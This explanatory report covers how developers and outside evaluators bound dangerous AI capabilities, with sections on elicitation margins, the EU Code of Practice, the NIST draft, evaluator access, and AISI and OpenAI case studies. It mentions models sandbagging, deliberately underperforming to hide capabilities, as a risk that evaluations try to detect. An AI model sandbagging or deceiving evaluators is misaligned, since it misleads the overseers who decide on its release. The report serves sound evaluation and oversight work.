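Redwood Research suggests dividing the time a model is in use into short periods in which conditions stay fixed. For each period, the developer tests the model under conditions at least as favorable to attackers as the current ones, and repeats the test when conditions change. Because a developer can't recall released weights, a bound used to justify releasing them would have to cover every method anyone might develop later, which no team can test. In its protocol, METR therefore asks developers to account for future fine-tuning before they publish a model.

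Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy required a new test after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced teams to run frequent tests rather than more thorough ones. Version 2.2 required a new assessment after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, even if the model had not changed. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure those improvements more precisely.

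A developer can also retest when something happens that undermines one of its allowances:

- A new harness or memory feature substantially improves similar models.
- Token prices fall enough for the expected attacker to exceed the budget that the bound assumed.
- Users get the model to do something that it failed to do in the test.
- More people gain access to fine-tuning, or someone steals the weights.
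- Reviewers find a fault in the tasks or the scoring.

The developer also needs a plan in case the new result is bad. Under the 2023 policy, if a deployed model proved more capable than the tests had indicated and could pass the danger tests, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Anthropic expected that the buffer would usually make a full withdrawal unnecessary.

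### Assuming that the capability is present

When developers can't establish a convincing upper bound, they can assume that the model has the dangerous capability and apply the stronger safeguards. OpenAI took a step in this direction with Astra in August 2026. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a few days of internal evaluations indicated significant advances in programming and cybersecurity. OpenAI concluded from these results and expert assessments that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical level.

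Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary but cited it, along with the Hugging Face incident, as a reason to strengthen monitoring and containment throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework.

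The advantage of this approach is that a developer can act before it has finished measuring. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had stated a similar rule explicitly. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would act as though the model had passed it. Anthropic expected there might be a substantial period in which it could neither show that a model was close to the threshold nor rule out the risk.

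Whether the precaution is worthwhile depends on how much harm the capability could cause. If there is a 5% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, and safeguards would prevent all the resulting harm, they are worth applying when the expected harm from an unprotected dangerous model is more than 20 times the burden they impose. That condition is easy to meet when the capability could cause mass casualties, but it may not be for lesser harms, because strict safeguards also delay releases and block legitimate users.

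A rule that applies whenever a developer can't rule something out could eventually cover every model, and test results would no longer affect the decision. OpenAI avoided this with Astra because it based its conclusion on evidence of rapid improvement, not merely on the absence of proof that the model was safe. But "cannot rule out" is not a measurable standard, and outsiders can't easily tell why one model meets it and another doesn't.

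METR proposed a different response when an early test indicates a possible risk. The developer would often pause and build more thorough evaluations before paying for expensive safeguards against a risk that may not exist. METR also recognized that a developer under commercial pressure could design the new tests to produce the result it wants, and called for independent experts to examine both the tests and the results.

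### The dispute over upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart doubt that a failed test can be strong evidence of inability, even after thorough elicitation. Redwood Research thinks elicitation can support an upper bound if certain assumptions hold. A developer would list the reasons a model might underperform, argue that training the model to follow instructions removes most of them, and give separate evidence that the others are unlikely. Redwood Research accepts that some underperformance may remain, as long as the safety margin is large enough to cover it.

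Barnett and Thiergart are right that evaluations can't establish unconditionally that a model can't do something, but Redwood Research doesn't claim they can. It calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and its bound applies only to a stated deployment in which the model and its environment stay fixed. The remaining disagreement is about whether anyone can justify the size of the margin.

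Turning a measured score into an upper bound depends largely on whether gains from elicitation are predictable. METR would like to run experiments that measure how scores rise with elicitation effort, much as researchers already do for training compute. If each further month of work reliably added less than the one before, a developer could extend the trend and add a margin for error. But if a new method sometimes doubled a score without warning, past results would not reliably predict the next one.

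The evidence so far is mixed. The new harnesses METR tried with GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 made little or no difference, but GPT-4 Turbo's gain from Naptime was larger than any margin a developer would plausibly have chosen. Some of the largest gains came from replacing a harness that suited the model badly. This gives some reason to expect smaller surprises once several independent teams, using different methods, have reached similar scores, but no such reason when a score comes from a single team.

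A conditional bound is therefore most believable when the score is far below the threshold, the success curve has flattened for reasons other than the protocol, and the weights are secure enough that the developer can act on a later test. It is weakest when a single success could cause a disaster. Redwood Research points out that a model might underperform on only a few tasks out of many. This would barely change its average score, so a margin of several points would give little protection if one of those tasks was dangerous.

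## Judging an evaluation report

A safety margin is only as good as the testing behind it, but most people who rely on an evaluation see only the published report. This is often a few pages of a system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. The evaluators may have omitted details that readers need to judge how much the score rules out.

The guidance from NAAIMES (2026), the international network that recommends separate tuning and evaluation sets, does not cover how to interpret results. OpenAI wants outside evaluators to state the claim, the content of the tasks, the system they tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and their checks for problems such as refusals and cheating. The table below turns most of that list into questions and adds the safety margin.

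### Seven questions for the reader

| Question | Without an answer, the reader can't conclude that |
|---|---|
| What do the evaluators claim? | the test suits the conclusion (a score from a fair comparison may be far below the model's best) |
| Which model version did they test, and with which safeguards? | a low score reflects inability and not refusals |
| Which harness and tools did the model have? | the fault lay in the model and not in the software around it |
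| How many tokens and attempts did it get? | an attacker who spends more would do no better |
| Was the score still rising at the largest budget? | the score is near the model's limit |
| How did they review failures and suspicious successes? | the failures were real and the successes honest |
| What margin did they leave below the danger threshold? | the model itself is below the threshold, and not just its score |

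How much an omission matters depends on the report's conclusion. If the evaluators conclude that a model can break into a certain kind of network, a missing description of the harness hardly matters, provided somebody checked that the model didn't cheat. If they conclude that the model can't, each omission leaves another possible explanation for the failure.

The number of attempts matters in both cases. Suppose a developer reports that a model solved 61% of its hacking tasks. If the model had one attempt at each task, it usually succeeded on the first try. If it had ten attempts at each and only one had to work, a model with a 9% chance of success per attempt on every task would get the same score.

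Readers should treat a vague answer as a missing one. A statement that the team "elicited the model thoroughly" gives no budget, harness or stopping point, so nobody can compare the effort with an attacker's. When a score was still improving, OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe it as performance under the harness and budget used, and say clearly that it is a lower-bound estimate.

### What signatories of the EU Code must do

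The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the few companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with those duties. The Commission's list of signatories includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act but can show compliance in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers, which include demanding access to models and ordering recalls, began on 2 August 2026.

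Under Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories commit to using "at least state-of-the-art techniques" to minimise both underelicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. These techniques include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, and changing the amount of inference compute, the harness or the tools. At a minimum, signatories must match the elicitation skills of the people who might misuse the model in the scenario being assessed. They must also match the model's expected use, for instance by giving it an equivalent harness.

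This is close to basing the budget B on the attacker, but the appendix gives no figures for B. The chapter is more specific about security. It defines the outside attackers a company may have to keep out as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Without a similar definition for elicitation, two signatories could assume very different attackers and both believe they had met the standard.

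Appendix 3 also covers the resources that an evaluation team should have:

- Adequate access to the model, including, as appropriate, its internal activity, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The appendix suggests that at least 20 business days suits most risks and methods.
- Enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and reruns.
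- Staff and engineering support, including to find bugs and refusals that lower scores artificially.

Signatories must also have qualified outside evaluators test the model, and must give them adequate resources of the same kinds. A signatory can skip outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

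Words such as "adequate" and "appropriate" leave signatories a lot of discretion. The appendix also doesn't apply to the lighter tests they run at intervals during development. A signatory's score may therefore come from a test that didn't meet these standards.

Before releasing a model, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report that would answer most of the seven questions. The report must explain how the signatory elicited the model, justify the decision to proceed, detail the safety margins and name the conditions under which the justification would fail. The signatory must update the report if that justification weakens, for example because users can now give the model more inference compute or testing methods have improved.

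The report also has to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples are enough to reveal a fault that affects most runs. But a fault that affects one run in ten will be absent from all five samples 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The AI Office can ask for more samples.

The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish a summary only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A company that leaves a margin out of its public system card hasn't necessarily broken its commitments, since the AI Office may have the figure, but public readers can't rely on a margin they haven't seen.

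*Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, compares the elicitation provisions with what eight developers had published. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it notes that Anthropic reported flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in some tests of chemical and biological risks. Such comparisons measure disclosure as much as practice, so a company that does careful work but publishes little will look worse than it is.

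### What NIST recommends

NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommends voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* page lists it as an initial public draft, released on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. The page lists no final version, so a report that cites AI 800-2 should specify which version its evaluators followed. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* notes that the NIST centre behind the draft has since changed its name from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

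The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary, the draft stresses recording settings such as reasoning effort and temperature. It also recommends canary strings, which are unique sequences in the test material that help evaluators check whether a model saw the questions during training.

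DCOD also describes fixed budgets, such as 500,000 weighted tokens for everything an agent reads and writes, which stop a model from winning by using unlimited computation. Such budgets are reasonable for comparing models, but they could be badly misleading in a test of what a model can't do. No model in AISI's tests completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, 60 times as many. An evaluator could follow the advice on fixed budgets, report them fully, and still get a score far below the model's best.

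NIST describes these benchmarks as particularly useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but doesn't present them as suitable for every purpose. It expects to publish guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. Readers can therefore use the draft to check whether a report explains its methods, but not whether the elicitation was strong enough.

### What outside evaluators need

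An outside evaluator can answer the reader's questions only if the developer provides enough time and access. The 20 business days suggested in the EU Code should be enough for a familiar test such as METR's time-horizon measurement, which usually takes at least one to two weeks. With only a few days, evaluators can run the tests but may not have time to read the failures, fix the harness and rerun the tests.

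Large token budgets also become expensive over repeated attempts. Ten attempts at one simulated network, with up to 100 million tokens each, can use a billion tokens. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers to pay all its outside assessors, either directly or by subsidising their use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results.

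Outside evaluators need a version of the model without safeguards to tell whether it is refusing a task or is unable to do it. OpenAI gave the organisations that tested GPT-5 for cybersecurity and biosafety risks versions with and without safeguards. It also invited biology experts to try their own scenarios from start to finish on a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice. But by default, OpenAI gives assessors only the versions it intends to release, and grants deeper access when it considers this necessary for the evaluation.

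Evaluators looking for sandbagging need the model's written reasoning too. METR and Apollo Research have had access to reasoning records in their OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5. Evaluators also need some privacy, because if a developer keeps copies of the test runs, private tasks may end up in the training data of its next model. OpenAI has agreed not to retain data where evaluators needed this, and signatories of the EU Code may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without permission.

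Finally, evaluators should be able to use the best harness the developer has. OpenAI has asked evaluators to use Codex, and it said in May 2026 that it was also giving them specific guidance on getting the most out of its models. Such advice can save weeks of work because the developer has already seen how the model fails. But evaluators who use only the developer's methods will miss the same things the developer did, so they also need time to try their own methods.

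Governments have also gained more access. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let US government evaluators test their models before and after release, including in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied models with reduced or no safeguards. The news agency ANI reports that in September Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same.

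### Access without evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) responds to these promises with the objection in its title. The objection is fair, because access makes a good test possible but doesn't guarantee one. In AISI's audit exercise, investigators had deeper access than most outside evaluators get and still misjudged three of the five models.

Readers should also ask who controls what evaluators publish. OpenAI reviews and approves its outside assessors' publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Excerpts from its contracts show that assessors need its written approval before publishing, and that the outputs of unreleased models count as confidential. A developer could follow these terms in good faith and still delay an unwelcome result until after a release. If a developer must approve reports before publication, readers can't assume the published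 results are typical of all the tests it commissioned.

Payment raises a similar concern. The EU Code requires independent evaluators to have no financial dependence on the developer. A single fee probably doesn't create such dependence, but an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer would be hard to call independent. A report should therefore state who paid for the work, who approved the text, and what access the evaluators had.

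### AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) is a short public post about hacking exercises and two simulated networks. It answers some of the seven questions well and others not at all.

| Question | What AISI discloses | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the model can do in hacking exercises and simulated attacks | Nothing important |
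| Version and safeguards | Claude Mythos Preview | The exact version, the reasoning setting and whether safeguards were on |
| Harness and tools | Network access and explicit instructions to attack | The harness and its memory features |
| Budget | Up to 50 million tokens on the harder exercises and 100 million on the networks | The number of attempts at the second network |
| Still rising? | Yes, on the networks, at 100 million tokens | Whether scores on the exercises were still rising |
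| Review of failures | Where the model got stuck on the second network | Causes of the other failures, and any checks for refusals or cheating |
| Margin | None | A danger threshold |

AISI didn't need to set a threshold, because it was describing what the model could do, not arguing that the model was safe to release. AISI describes The Last Ones in more detail in a separate paper.

The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI says this average is based on five runs but doesn't give the number of exercises, so a reader can't calculate a confidence interval. On The Last Ones, the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate. This result shows that the model can finish the attack but gives little information about how reliably it does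 so.

Comparisons with other models need similar care. AISI ran Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ten times each with up to 100 million tokens. For Opus 4.5 and two other models, it used 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that. A change in these last three models' curves around 10 million tokens could partly reflect the drop in the number of runs.

Mythos Preview didn't complete the second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. AISI warns that this doesn't necessarily mean the model is weak at such attacks, because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer sections. Even ten failures in ten attempts would be compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. In May, Shah reported that a newer version had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer version may be better, so its success doesn't prove that the April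 model could have done it, but it does show that the April failure wasn't a lasting limit on Mythos.

AISI concludes that the model is "at least capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it has access to the network, and the post supports no stronger conclusion. AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended systems, because the simulated networks had no active defenders and setting off alerts carried no penalty. The score is a lower bound on what the model can do on these networks, but it may overstate what the model would achieve against a company that was watching for intruders.

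### OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss

In their worst-case study of gpt-oss-120b, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argued that the model fell short of a danger threshold, so readers need more information to judge the study than they need for AISI's post. The study includes most of it, such as the attacker's budget, the version and tools tested, and the effect of refusals.

The margin below OpenAI's High threshold is harder to judge, because the comparison with o3 doesn't show how far below the threshold o3 was, or how much improvement would have come from better training data or a more elaborate harness.

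OpenAI asked outside experts to review the methods and results rather than repeat the experiment because, it said, few organisations outside the large AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise to repeat it. Over several weeks, the reviewers saw records of the tests and details of the training, and their recommendations led to changes in the final procedure. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and explained why it rejected others. The rejected ones deserve a close look because they may point to untested ways of raising the score. Reviewers who can't train the model themselves can criticise the methods they are shown and suggest others, but they can't find out what the alternatives would have achieved.

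The study shows at most that a skilled team, using the data and harnesses OpenAI had, did not bring the model to the High threshold in biology. It doesn't rule out that someone could.
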